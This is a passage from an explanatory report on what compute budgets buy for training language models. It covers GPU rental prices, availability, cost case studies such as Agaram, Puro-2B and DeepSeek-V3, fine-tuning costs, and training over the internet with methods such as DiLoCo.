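The H100, the oldest of these chips, was the best value for training in BF16. At the late-November prices and 40% utilisation, a dollar bought 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on an H100, 3.4 × 10¹⁷ on a B200 and 2.1 × 10¹⁷ on an H200. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but cost 2.3 times as much to rent. Its larger memory explains part of the difference, since a model that needs two H100s may fit on one H200, but even per gigabyte of memory the H200 cost about a third more. Most of the demand probably came from companies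 running very large models, for which memory matters more than arithmetic speed.

### Why the measures disagree

Three measures of H100 rental prices diverged in the first quarter of 2026. Ornn's price fell to about 23% below its January level, SemiAnalysis' composite index barely changed, from $2.82 to $2.80, and the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts rose by 32%. In early March, renting an H200 short-term cost less on Ornn's index than renting an H100 on a one-year contract, although the H200 is the better chip.

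These prices measure different things. A listed price is what a provider asks, whether or not anyone pays it, and it can stay the same for months even when no machines are left to rent. A transaction price covers only rentals that took place. A contract price reflects what both sides expect over the coming year, so it can rise when they fear a shortage, even if renting a machine for tonight is still cheap. SemiAnalysis has found that listed prices often change only after contract prices do. The low spot prices may also partly reflect which machines were left. If customers with good on-demand machines refused to give them up, as SemiAnalysis reports, more of the machines on the short-term market would have been slow or unreliable.

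The two measures also weight prices differently. The October transaction index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, and large customers get discounts. The listing sample had about one price per provider, so an expensive company with few customers counted almost as much as a cheap one with thousands. EconoTimes warns against comparing the $2.74 and $3.53 figures directly, because they use different data and cover different periods. A person renting one machine with a credit card pays a listed price, but can choose a listing below the median.

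AWS uses "spot" to mean interruptible rental, while index makers use it for any short-term rental at the current price. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy, a long-established publisher of oil and gas prices, began publishing separate daily prices for on-demand and interruptible GPU rental. The prices cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300 in the United States.

Two news reports based on the same data gave different figures for how much GPU rents rose in 2026. The data came from Ornn, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) used it in a post about rents that autumn. Asianet Newsable reported that rents since January had risen by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200, 65% for the RTX PRO 6000 and 35% for the H100. An iXBT article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gave 143%, 111%, 73% and 54% for the same four GPUs, and 9% for the A100.

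Asianet also reports that rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if the chips had lost value evenly over six years. Those are exactly iXBT's lowest and highest figures, so iXBT probably mistook this gap for the rise since January. The gap and the rise must be measured from different dates or prices, though, because a rent that has risen by 160% should be more than 160% above the level expected from depreciation, which has fallen since January. Whichever report is right, rents for the H200 and B200 more than doubled, and rent for the H100 rose by between a third and a half.

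Several companies that publish these prices also have a stake in the market. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers and helps AI laboratories find GPUs to rent. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that Ornn routes spare capacity to start-ups that want short contracts. a16z's cryptocurrency fund led Ornn's first large investment round in June, so a16z promoted figures from a company it has invested in, and those figures made the company's business look important. Silicon Data doesn't arrange rentals, but the exchange operator CME is waiting for regulators to approve futures contracts based on Silicon Data's indices.

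None of this shows that the numbers are wrong. The website that carries Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* describes the company's index as "settled" hourly prices, which suggests completed rentals rather than asking prices. SemiAnalysis correctly predicted further price rises in spring, but it also told its clients about SpaceX's price cuts in November. Its claims about buyers' desperation deserve more caution because they rest largely on its own experience as a go-between.

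### How many GPUs a customer can get at once

Renters who can afford the hourly price may still find no GPUs available. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis looked for eight machines with eight H100s or H200s each, 64 GPUs in all. Half the providers it asked had nothing left, and most said no such GPUs were about to come off contract. Some of the largest specialist clouds had stopped renting out single machines. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September, and some tenants were subletting parts of their clusters.

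A price index doesn't show this kind of shortage, because a provider with no free machines can leave its price unchanged. In SemiAnalysis' price history, on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, yet the composite index fell by three cents between February and March. Ornn still reported prices, so some short-term rentals continued, but a new customer could not count on finding a machine.

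The shortage lasted into November for some companies. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes start-ups that lease GPUs and resell the capacity. They were finding it harder to get enough GPUs, and some had begun to buy their own.

Within weeks, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. According to NOWnews, which relays that report, an executive at one company that runs models for others saw multi-year rental rates for some advanced chips fall by 30–40%. Eugene Cheah, head of Featherless AI, had signed leases of three to five years on two Blackwell chips at up to 20% below the October average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They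 Don’t Need* cited brokers who suspected that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed.

Much of this evidence consists of anecdotes about multi-year leases, which few small customers sign. SpaceX's price cut is more relevant to them because it applied to small clusters on short terms. CafeF reports that analysts at New Street Research see the cut as an adjustment, not a crash. They think it brought small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid. If so, small customers had been paying 25% to 55% more than large ones for the same chips.

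In early December a customer could rent a single machine with up to eight GPUs by the hour. The rental has no fixed end, but on a marketplace the owner can withdraw the machine. For larger jobs, AWS sells reservations of up to 64 eight-GPU machines, or 512 GPUs, for up to six months, but the customer still needs to find a free slot. SpaceX's supply of about 50,000 H200s would be available from early 2027, though probably in large blocks.

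Nobody seems to have repeated SemiAnalysis' search for 64 GPUs since spring, so any figure for December is a guess. Renting eight H100s the same day, or 64 within a week or two, seems realistic after the market softened in November. Renting several hundred would probably require talking to a salesperson, paying a deposit and signing a contract for several months.

### What each budget buys

The October transaction price of $2.74 is the best figure for late 2026 because it comes from completed rentals and has a known date. At that price and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 46% more than on an H200 at the August listing price of $4.00. The table also shows what the four budgets buy at the October listing median and at SemiAnalysis's highest and lowest H100 prices since the start of 2024. The highest is the composite index of early 2024, and the lowest is the middle of the one-year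 contract range in October 2025.

| Budget | FLOP at $5.78 (early 2024) | FLOP at $3.53 (listings, October 2026) | FLOP at $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | FLOP at $1.70 (contracts, October 2025) | H100s for 30 days at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 2 or 3 |
| $100,000 | 2.5 × 10²² | 4.0 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² | 51 |
| $1 million | 2.5 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²³ | 5.2 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 507 |
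| $10 million | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 5,069 |

The highest price for this chip within the three years is 3.4 times the lowest. The difference in utilisation between a beginner (10%) and a competent user (40%) is larger, at a factor of four, so someone with $5,000 may gain more from spending a week tuning the software than from waiting for lower prices.

The $1.70 column is mostly out of reach for the two smaller budgets, because even at that price one machine with eight H100s costs $119,000 for a year. A group with $100,000 would have to share the contract or find a provider willing to rent out fewer GPUs. In 2025, $1 million could rent 64 H100s for a year at the contract price, with about $47,000 left over. At the March 2026 price, the same 64 GPUs cost $1.32 million for a year.

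Availability limits the rentals in the last column. With $1 million, a customer can pay for 507 H100s for a month, but in spring 2026 SemiAnalysis had trouble finding an eighth of that number. Spread over a year, the same money rents about 42 GPUs, or five machines, which is much easier to arrange and produces the same number of FLOP. However, the model then takes a year to train instead of a month. With $10 million, a customer could rent some 5,000 GPUs for a month, which few providers would consider, or about 417 for a year.

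### Gaming and workstation cards for rent

The RTX 5090 is available on public rental sites, although Luo and colleagues, who trained on the card, claim that licence terms keep it off them. NVIDIA's licence for its gaming-card drivers does forbid their use in data centres, which deters the large clouds. In early September 2026, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which collects prices from more than 35 providers, listed the RTX 5090 from $0.138 an hour and the RTX 4090 from $0.060. Another price tracker, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)*, also includes the RTX 5090 among the cards it tracks on sites such as Runpod and Vast.ai.

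A renter would still have trouble reproducing the work of Luo and colleagues, which used up to 96 cards and a modified NVIDIA driver. A marketplace machine usually has at most eight cards, and its owner controls the driver.

The lowest prices on these sites don't reliably show what a customer will pay. An owner renting out an RTX 5090 at $0.138 an hour would earn almost nothing after paying $0.13 an hour for electricity at US household rates. GPUTable's lowest H100 price on the same day was $0.158, about a seventeenth of the October transaction price. Such figures may be minimum bids for interruptible rental, prices for a fraction of a GPU, or errors.

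Listings for whole machines are more believable. On 3 December 2026, Vast.ai offered a machine with eight RTX 4090s for $3.74 an hour, or $0.47 per card. Each card had 48 GB of memory, twice the standard amount, so someone must have rebuilt the cards to add memory. At that price, a dollar buys about 5.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly the same as on an H100 at $2.74 an hour. The H100 is the better choice for most training at these prices because it has more memory and much faster links to other GPUs.

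On the same day, Runpod offered the 300-watt Max-Q version of the workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, on demand for $0.50 an hour. By NVIDIA's figures, this version is about 12% slower than the standard card, which leaves about 440 TFLOP/s in BF16. At 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 2.5 times as much as on an H100 at the October price. With $5,000, a student could rent one card with 96 GB of memory for 10,000 hours, more than a year of continuous use, and get 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. This assumes the card stays available at that price, but the price comes from a single listing on one day and may not last.

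These rental prices weaken the case for buying. An RTX PRO 6000 at $16,000 costs as much as 32,000 hours of rental at $0.50, or more than three and a half years of nonstop use, before electricity. For the chip in the DGX Spark, which Vast.ai offered at $0.32 an hour, the equivalent is about two and a half years. The case for buying an RTX 5090 is stronger, though weaker than it was in August. Renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour, instead of an H200 at $4.00, brings the cost of matching an RTX 5090's BF16 arithmetic to $0.58 an hour. At that rate, an $8,000 machine takes two years of constant use to pay for itself, up from 15 months.

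## Models that small budgets have trained at one site

At the October 2026 price of an H100, $5,000 buys about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP if the job reaches 40% utilisation. Groups with roughly that much money have trained complete language models, and several have published their costs. Each run below used GPUs at one site, joined by fast local links, which avoided the problems of training over the internet. The published costs are hard to compare because some cover one successful run and others cover a whole project, including the failures.

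### GPT-2 for less than $100

Reproducing GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, has become a standard exercise for people learning to train language models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, originally cost about $43,000 to train. In July 2024 he reproduced that version in 24 hours on eight H100s for $672.

In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, a compact set of programs that covers every step from raw text to a chatbot in a web browser. Its cheapest setting trains a model with 560 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, using 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training takes about four hours on eight H100s and costs roughly $100. The model scored slightly below GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of language understanding and knowledge. By the end of January 2026, an improved version matched GPT-2's score in three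 hours for $73.

A separate contest, started by the researcher Keller Jordan, uses the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Contestants try to train it to a fixed prediction error on web text as fast as possible on eight H100s. The time to beat in 2024 was 45 minutes. By May 2025 the record was under three minutes, and a run of that length costs about a dollar at October 2026 prices. At that price people can test hundreds of ideas, some of which also work at larger scales. Muon, an optimiser from this contest, is now common in much larger runs.

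None of these models is much use as an assistant. They write fluent sentences, but they invent facts and fail at most tasks that take more than one step.

### A few thousand dollars

Training a model with one to three billion parameters costs a few thousand dollars. The Apple study *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,000 H100 GPU-hours to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Those hours would cost about $2,740 at the October 2026 price.

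*Search From the Start* (2026), which compares ordinary pretraining with a version designed for web search, reports somewhat larger training runs. Its main experiments used 2,240 B200 GPU-hours to train eight models, the largest with 3.3 billion parameters. One of the largest models took 2.35 × 10²¹ FLOP, so it accounted for about 840 of those GPU-hours. At late-2026 rents of $6.50 to $9.50 an hour for a B200, training it would cost about $5,500–8,000.

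The best-documented project in this range is a chatbot for Tamil. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes how three people, two of them volunteers, trained it from scratch. They chose the model's size to fit a pretraining budget of about $4,000, which would buy about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that was enough to train a model of about 2.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The run took 149 hours on eight rented H100s, without a restart, and cost $4,765 in cloud credits, or $4.00 per GPU-hour.

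The training rule gives 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the run, which implies a utilisation of 18%. At 40%, the run would have finished in less than three days and cost about $2,100. Utilisation works out at 22% for the Apple run and about 34% for the B200 runs in *Search From the Start*. The smallest models in that study, with 360 million parameters, reached 11% on H200s. For models of this size, 20% is probably a more realistic assumption than 40% unless someone on the team knows how to tune the software.

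Agaram is good at translating English into Tamil, the task its makers cared about most. It scored 56.9 out of 100 on FLORES, a standard translation test, compared with 49.2 for Sarvam-1, an Indian model of similar size, and 49.3 for Google's much more expensive Gemma 4 E4B. Part of the advantage comes from Agaram's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It uses 1.55 tokens per Tamil word, while the tokenizer in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 uses 9.44, so the same training budget covers about six times as much Tamil.

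The model does poorly on factual questions, however. On a Tamil version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scored 25%, the same as guessing. When Kumaresan and colleagues had an AI judge grade its replies to 50 everyday questions, half were usable, and most of the others contained factual errors. When asked to name the two-bladed tool that cuts paper, it answered "knife". They suggest that too little training text may be the reason, since Sarvam-1 was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, 80 times as many as this model.

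The whole project cost about $13,900, nearly three times as much as the final pretraining run. The total includes a first model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the team never released. They spent about three weeks on failed attempts to start its training on rented machines. Later, the rented server shut itself down before anyone had copied the finished model, and they had to repeat the last 4,221 steps. After two months of post-training, the best version gave usable answers to 8 of 100 test prompts, so they started again with new data and a new tokenizer.

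The $13,900 figure leaves out wages, electricity and the two DGX Sparks that generated training conversations and ran most of the tests. At the October 2026 price, the pair would cost another $13,900.

### Puro-2B

Luo and colleagues achieved much more with a slightly larger sum. They trained Puro-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on 28 times as much text as Agaram. The first phase used mostly English web pages. The second added more mathematics and code, and ran on more cards because of the computing time from Yanfu Investments.

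| | First phase | Second phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| RTX 5090s | 24 | 96 | |
| Days | 10.4 | 7.2 | 17.6 |
| GPU-hours | 6,009 | 16,505 | 22,514 |
| Measured speed per card (TFLOP/s) | 238 | 192 | |
| FLOP, from parameters and tokens | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 1.15 × 10²² | 1.68 × 10²² |
| FLOP, from GPU-hours and speed | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 1.14 × 10²² | 1.66 × 10²² |
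| Cost at $0.31 per GPU-hour | $1,840 | $5,050 | $6,890 |

The two FLOP counts agree within each phase as well as in total.

Each card ran 19% slower in the second phase, because with 96 cards a larger share of the time goes to exchanging data. At the first phase's speed per card, the second phase would have needed about 3,200 fewer GPU-hours and cost about $1,000 less. The extra money was worth spending because the second phase would have taken 23 days on 24 cards instead of seven.

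Puro-2B averaged 57.8 across 15 tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, from June 2024, averaged 55.1, and its successor Qwen2.5-1.5B, from September 2024, averaged 60.7. Puro-2B almost matched Qwen2.5-1.5B on HumanEval, a programming test (31.1% against 31.7%), but was well behind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (59.7% against 67.7%). Luo and colleagues ran every model through the same tests. They did not check all their training text for copies of the test questions, so Puro-2B's scores may be slightly too high.

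A cheaper version, which stopped after 480 billion tokens of the second phase, cost $4,370 and scored 55.5, just above Qwen2-1.5B's 55.1.

### Where Puro-2B saved money

The largest saving comes from the cards. At the prices Luo and colleagues assumed, an RTX 5090 provides about 2.7 times as much peak computation per dollar as a rented H200. To use the RTX 5090s effectively, the team modified the driver and divided the model in a way that needs little communication between cards.

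FP8 saved about a quarter of the GPU-hours, after allowing for its slightly higher loss. Over the full run, that means about 22,700 GPU-hours instead of 30,300, a saving of $2,300 at the team's rate.

Puro-2B used MuonH, a variant of the Muon optimiser. An optimiser is the procedure that turns each computed correction into a change in the parameters. With ordinary Muon, the parameters grow and shrink during training, so the same learning rate can produce a large relative change at one moment and a small one later. MuonH holds the overall size of each block of parameters fixed, which gives the developer direct control over the relative size of each change. It saved about 16% of the computation in models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Puro-2B was trained on 700 tokens per parameter, and nobody has measured whether the saving is the same there.

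Many public collections of training text include a quality score for each document. In the second phase, the team used these scores to sort the documents within each collection and showed the model the best ones last. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, but the model would then have learned little from the best text. The team therefore kept the rate constant for the last 29 billion tokens and averaged six late versions of the model to reduce noise.

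When trained on the same text in random order with a normal learning rate, the model scored 56.0 instead of 57.8. Luo and colleagues estimate that reaching 57.8 with randomly ordered text would have cost $16,550, or 2.4 times the actual cost.

That factor is much less certain than the 1.8-point difference it is based on. No run with random order cost more than $6,900, so the $16,550 comes from extending a fitted curve well past the last measurement. On that curve, doubling the second-phase spending adds only about one point, so even a small improvement in score corresponds to a large saving. The last measured doubling, from 480 to 960 billion tokens, added less than half a point.

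The highest-rated text may also contain more of the test questions. But after both models were fine-tuned on mathematics and code, the model trained on sorted text still scored higher on GSM8K, with 76.1% against 74.1% for the other model. The ordering probably helps, but it is hard to express the benefit in money.

### How much Puro-2B would cost someone else

The $6,900 figure depends on Luo and colleagues' own rate of $0.31 per GPU-hour. They derived it from a cost of 12,000 yuan ($1,763) a month for a server with eight RTX 5090s, or about $106,000 over five years. The rate assumes that the server runs every hour of those five years and needs no expensive repairs.

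A group without such a cluster would have to rent GPUs. On H100s at the October 2026 price and 40% utilisation, the same computation costs about $32,000 in BF16, or about $20,000 with the same mixture of FP8 and BF16. Someone with $5,000 cannot train Puro-2B on rented H100s, but a group with $100,000 could do so several times.

The price also affects the comparison with other models. Luo and colleagues estimate the cost of reproducing several small models, but they price most of them at $3.25 per H100-hour. By the same method, with an assumed utilisation of 70%, Puro-2B would cost about $21,900. That is still less than any other model that scores above 50 in their comparison, but the next cheapest would cost less than twice as much, rather than five times as much.

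The figure covers only the final run, so it also leaves out the runs used to fit the curve. The team repeated the second phase five times with randomly ordered text, in runs of 60 billion to 960 billion tokens. Based on their token counts, those five runs cost about $9,800 at the team's own rate, more than the final run.

The $6,900 figure is still a fair guide to the cost of repeating the final run. The team published the data, code and model, so another group with similar hardware could repeat that run without paying for the experiments that led to it, although developing a new recipe would cost more.

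### Between $30,000 and $1 million

The table shows Luo and colleagues' cost estimate for each model and the model's average score on the same 15 tests. The estimates give a rough picture of the next two budget tiers.

| Model | Estimated cost | Basis | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Deep-1.5B | $36,000 | tokens | 63.5 |
| YuLan-Mini-2.4B | $48,000 | tokens | 58.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | $84,000 | tokens | 55.1 |
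| Instella-3B | $100,000 | tokens | 55.2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | $200,000 | GPU-hours | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | $217,000 | tokens | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | $479,000 | tokens | 65.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | $719,000 | GPU-hours | 65.9 |

The estimates based on tokens are mostly too low because they assume that the developers reached 70% utilisation on H100s. YuLan-Mini's developers reported 52%. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on about 11 trillion tokens using 384 H100s for 24 days, a utilisation of about 25%. If the estimate for SmolLM3 had assumed 70%, the table would list it at about $260,000.

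Even so, the table shows that the quality of small models depends only partly on cost. Falcon-H1-Deep did better than models that cost several times as much. OLMoE, which cost about $200,000, scored lower than Puro-2B. Data and training methods also matter a great deal at this size, and newer models generally benefit from improvements in both.

JetMoE, an 8-billion-parameter model from early 2024, used a similar amount of computation to Puro-2B. It activates about 2 billion parameters per token and was trained on 1.25 trillion tokens, which took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Its developers reported using 30,000 H100 GPU-hours and spending just under $100,000, and they claimed better results than Meta's Llama 2 7B.

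With $1 million, a group could repeat SmolLM3's training run at October 2026 prices and have almost $400,000 left for trial runs. It would need 384 H100s for most of a month, and for much of 2026 these would have been harder to get than the money.

### Between $1 million and $10 million

In 2022 a small budget was enough to train a model as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites Meta's OPT-175B, one of the few models whose training hardware and cost are both public. Meta trained it for 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, for a total of $1.98 million.

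A model's final training run can cost much less than the whole project. BLOOM-176B, built by a large international group of volunteers and researchers, cost $2–5 million including preliminary experiments, according to its developers. The final run used 37% of the project's energy. If the project cost €3 million, as the grant description suggests, and spending was proportional to energy use, the final run cost about $1.2 million. Agaram's final pretraining run took up a similar share of its project's budget (34%), although that project was several hundred times smaller.

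For the same BLOOM run, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates a cost of $1.99 million at cloud prices and $0.8 million for an owner who spreads the hardware's cost over its working life. The same kind of gap separates Puro-2B's $6,900 from the $20,000 or more that a renter would pay.

The most disputed training cost in this range is that of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024 by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek's technical report puts the cost at $5.576 million, assuming $2 an hour for 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

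The arithmetic is plausible. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training rule gives

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pretraining took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours, which would have taken about 54 days on 2,048 GPUs. The H800 is as fast as the H100 in BF16, so the GPU-hours imply a utilisation of about 35% of the BF16 peak. That is good but not extraordinary, especially as DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8.

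In January 2025 many news reports treated DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure as the cost of building a company that could compete with OpenAI. DeepSeek had not claimed this, and wrote in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. SemiAnalysis estimated that month that DeepSeek had by then spent well over $500 million on GPUs. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that the model continued an existing trend of falling costs and that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories.

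These claims are compatible because a company can spend $5.6 million on a final run while owning hardware worth a hundred times as much, which it also uses to serve customers and train other models. The critics' figures are outside estimates, and neither the critics nor DeepSeek has published a full account of the experiments behind V3. If the final run took about a third of the project's computation, as in the BLOOM and Agaram projects, all the computation would have cost around $16 million, but a laboratory that invents new methods may well use a larger share of its computation for experiments.

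The $5.6 million figure is relevant to a group with $10 million only if it can follow a published recipe and get it right the first time. At the October 2026 H100 price, the same GPU-hours would cost $7.6 million, leaving $2.4 million for data, engineers, interruptions and mistakes.

### Adapting a model that already exists

Most people with small budgets start from an open-weight model, whose developer has already paid for pretraining, and change its behaviour with much less computation than training from scratch would take.

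The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model continues training on examples of good answers. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one pass through 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each takes 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the training rule, or about 35 minutes on an H100. Memory is a bigger problem, because standard training would need about 112 GB for this model. Most hobbyists therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The original parameters can also be stored in 4 bits each, so that a model of this size fits on an ordinary gaming card.

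Reported costs for real projects are somewhat higher. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that inspects a software project and selects a larger model to fix a given bug. Fine-tuning cost about $86. Collecting the training data, which required running several larger models to attempt the repairs, cost about $370. The evaluation cost $545–560, more than the fine-tuning and data collection combined. The system cut the cost of a repair from $0.76 to $0.14, so it would recover the cost of building it after about 750 repairs.

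*ML-Agent* (2025) also reports spending more on training data than on training, for a 7-billion-parameter model that carries out machine-learning experiments. Collecting examples from a commercial model cost $214, and fine-tuning cost $79. A round of reinforcement learning added only $29, because the model practised single steps instead of working through whole tasks each time. These figures are estimates rather than actual bills.

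Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power when a model has to produce long attempts at hard problems, because each attempt requires inference and many attempts fail and teach the model little. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, took about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $294,000, or about 5% of the stated cost of V3. A group with $1 million could afford the same number of GPU-hours, but it would also need enough memory to hold the model's 671 billion parameters.

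Reflection AI spent far more on this stage. Its four weeks of reinforcement learning for Beam used about 7 million GPU-hours, which would cost $19 million even at the October price of an H100. A buyer with $10 million could have paid for about half of that. The share of computation used for reinforcement learning therefore varies widely, and a group that wants to improve a model at one narrow task may need very little.

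Kumaresan and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between training a model from scratch and adapting an existing one. They fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B on an earlier set of their own Tamil conversations, using LoRA on a single DGX Spark. The adapted Gemma gave usable answers to 34 of the 50 everyday questions, compared with 25 for Agaram, the model trained from scratch. With only 50 questions, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

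Agaram scored much higher than the fine-tuned Gemma at translating from English into Tamil, 56.9 against 40.2. Fine-tuning had lowered Gemma's score from 49.3, probably because the earlier conversations contained little translation. The team used better data for the final Agaram, so the comparison is slightly unfair to Gemma. For a general chatbot, adapting an existing model seems to be the better use of a small budget. Training from scratch makes more sense for a language that existing models handle badly, or for research that requires control over the training data.

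### How far these models are from the best

On the original English MMLU, Puro-2B scored 57.4%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 70% in 2022. By this measure, a final run costing $6,900 in 2026 produced a model that ranks between the leading models of 2020 and 2022. The comparison overstates Puro-2B's relative ability, because recent small models train on text that resembles exam questions much more closely than GPT-3's training text did.

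DeepSeek-V3 is much more capable than Puro-2B. Before post-training, it scored 87.1% on MMLU and 65.2% on HumanEval, about twice Puro-2B's result in programming. This put it close to the leading models when it appeared at the end of 2024, but two years later the best models are far ahead of it. Their developers have largely stopped reporting MMLU, on which strong models now score too close to the maximum to tell them apart. Instead, they use programming jobs that take a skilled person many hours and unsolved mathematics problems.

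Models with two or three billion parameters are far below that level. In an informal test, Agaram failed every question that required several steps of reasoning. It solved 14 of 40 puzzles that each had a single correct answer, and only 17 when shown worked examples. The examples helped a great deal with arithmetic problems but not at all with logic and ordering problems.

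## Pooling computers over the internet

Each group in the previous section trained its models on GPUs that it owned or rented in one place. Many more GPUs are in private computers, university departments and small companies, and several projects have connected some of them over the internet to train a single model. This works, with some loss of efficiency, but the largest run so far used servers that hardly anyone could keep at home.

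Large companies also spread training over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. The runs below instead pool machines from many owners. Whether pooling works matters to governments because a single large data centre is easy to detect, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out.

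### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The standard way to train on many GPUs is data-parallel training. Each machine holds a copy of the model and processes different text to compute gradients, which are corrections to the model's parameters. After every step, the machines average their gradients and make the same change to every copy.

For a model with 10 billion parameters, the gradients take up 20 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits each. With the usual averaging procedure, each machine sends about twice that amount and receives as much. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s) as a typical home upload speed, at which one exchange takes

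40 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 5,300 seconds

or 89 minutes. A link of 50 GB per second between two data-centre servers does the same job in 0.8 seconds. At 8.4 million tokens per step, training this model on 200 billion tokens takes about 24,000 steps. Home connections would therefore need four years for the exchanges alone, while the data-centre links would need about five hours, and much of that can overlap with computation. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, Epoch AI puts the time on home connections at 5,000 years.

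### Exchanging updates less often

Most pooled runs build on DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. Every participant starts from the same parameters θ and trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text, ending with slightly different parameters θₘ. The participants then average their changes and apply the result to the shared model:

Δ = average of (θ − θₘ) over all participants

v ← 0.9 v + Δ

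θ ← θ − α (0.9 v + Δ)

Here α sets the size of the shared update, and v is a running total of earlier updates, which keeps the model moving in a consistent direction. Everyone downloads the new θ and starts the next round. With H = 500, the 89-minute exchange happens once every 500 steps, which averages about 11 seconds per step.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with eight participants and a 150-million-parameter model. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of computation. Ordinary training did better, at 14.72, when it divided that computation into eight times as many smaller steps, but this takes eight times as long. Increasing the number of local steps between communications from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

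Adding participants brought diminishing returns. With 64 participants instead of eight, the run used eight times as much text and computation, yet perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) held the total amount of text fixed and had participants exchange updates every 30 steps. Splitting the work among eight participants raised the loss by 3.9% for a model with 35 million parameters, but by only 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. With two participants, the larger model's loss was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

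Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate, 10,000 participants would need six times as many FLOP as a single cluster to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested close to that many participants, so the sixfold estimate is very rough.

### Compressing the updates

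Participants can also shrink their updates by storing each number with fewer bits or by sending only the largest changes. Covenant-72B, the largest of the pooled runs below, used both methods. Its software divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146.

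The sender keeps a record e of what it left out and adds most of it to the next update:

sent = compress(0.95 e + Δₘ)

e ← 0.95 e + Δₘ − sent

where Δₘ is that participant's own change. A small change that keeps recurring therefore adds up until it is large enough to send.

Even after compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, and each participant has to download one from each of up to 20 others. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds per exchange, with download speeds limited to "500 Mb/s". If that means megabits, downloading 20 updates would take more than ten minutes. The figures fit much better if it means megabytes, or 4 gigabits per second, which is far faster than most home connections.

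The loss in quality from compression is hard to isolate at this scale because no one has trained the same 72-billion-parameter model without compression. Epoch AI considers the loss modest, noting that INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained on pooled computers, is about as capable as a conventionally trained model that used a similar amount of computation.

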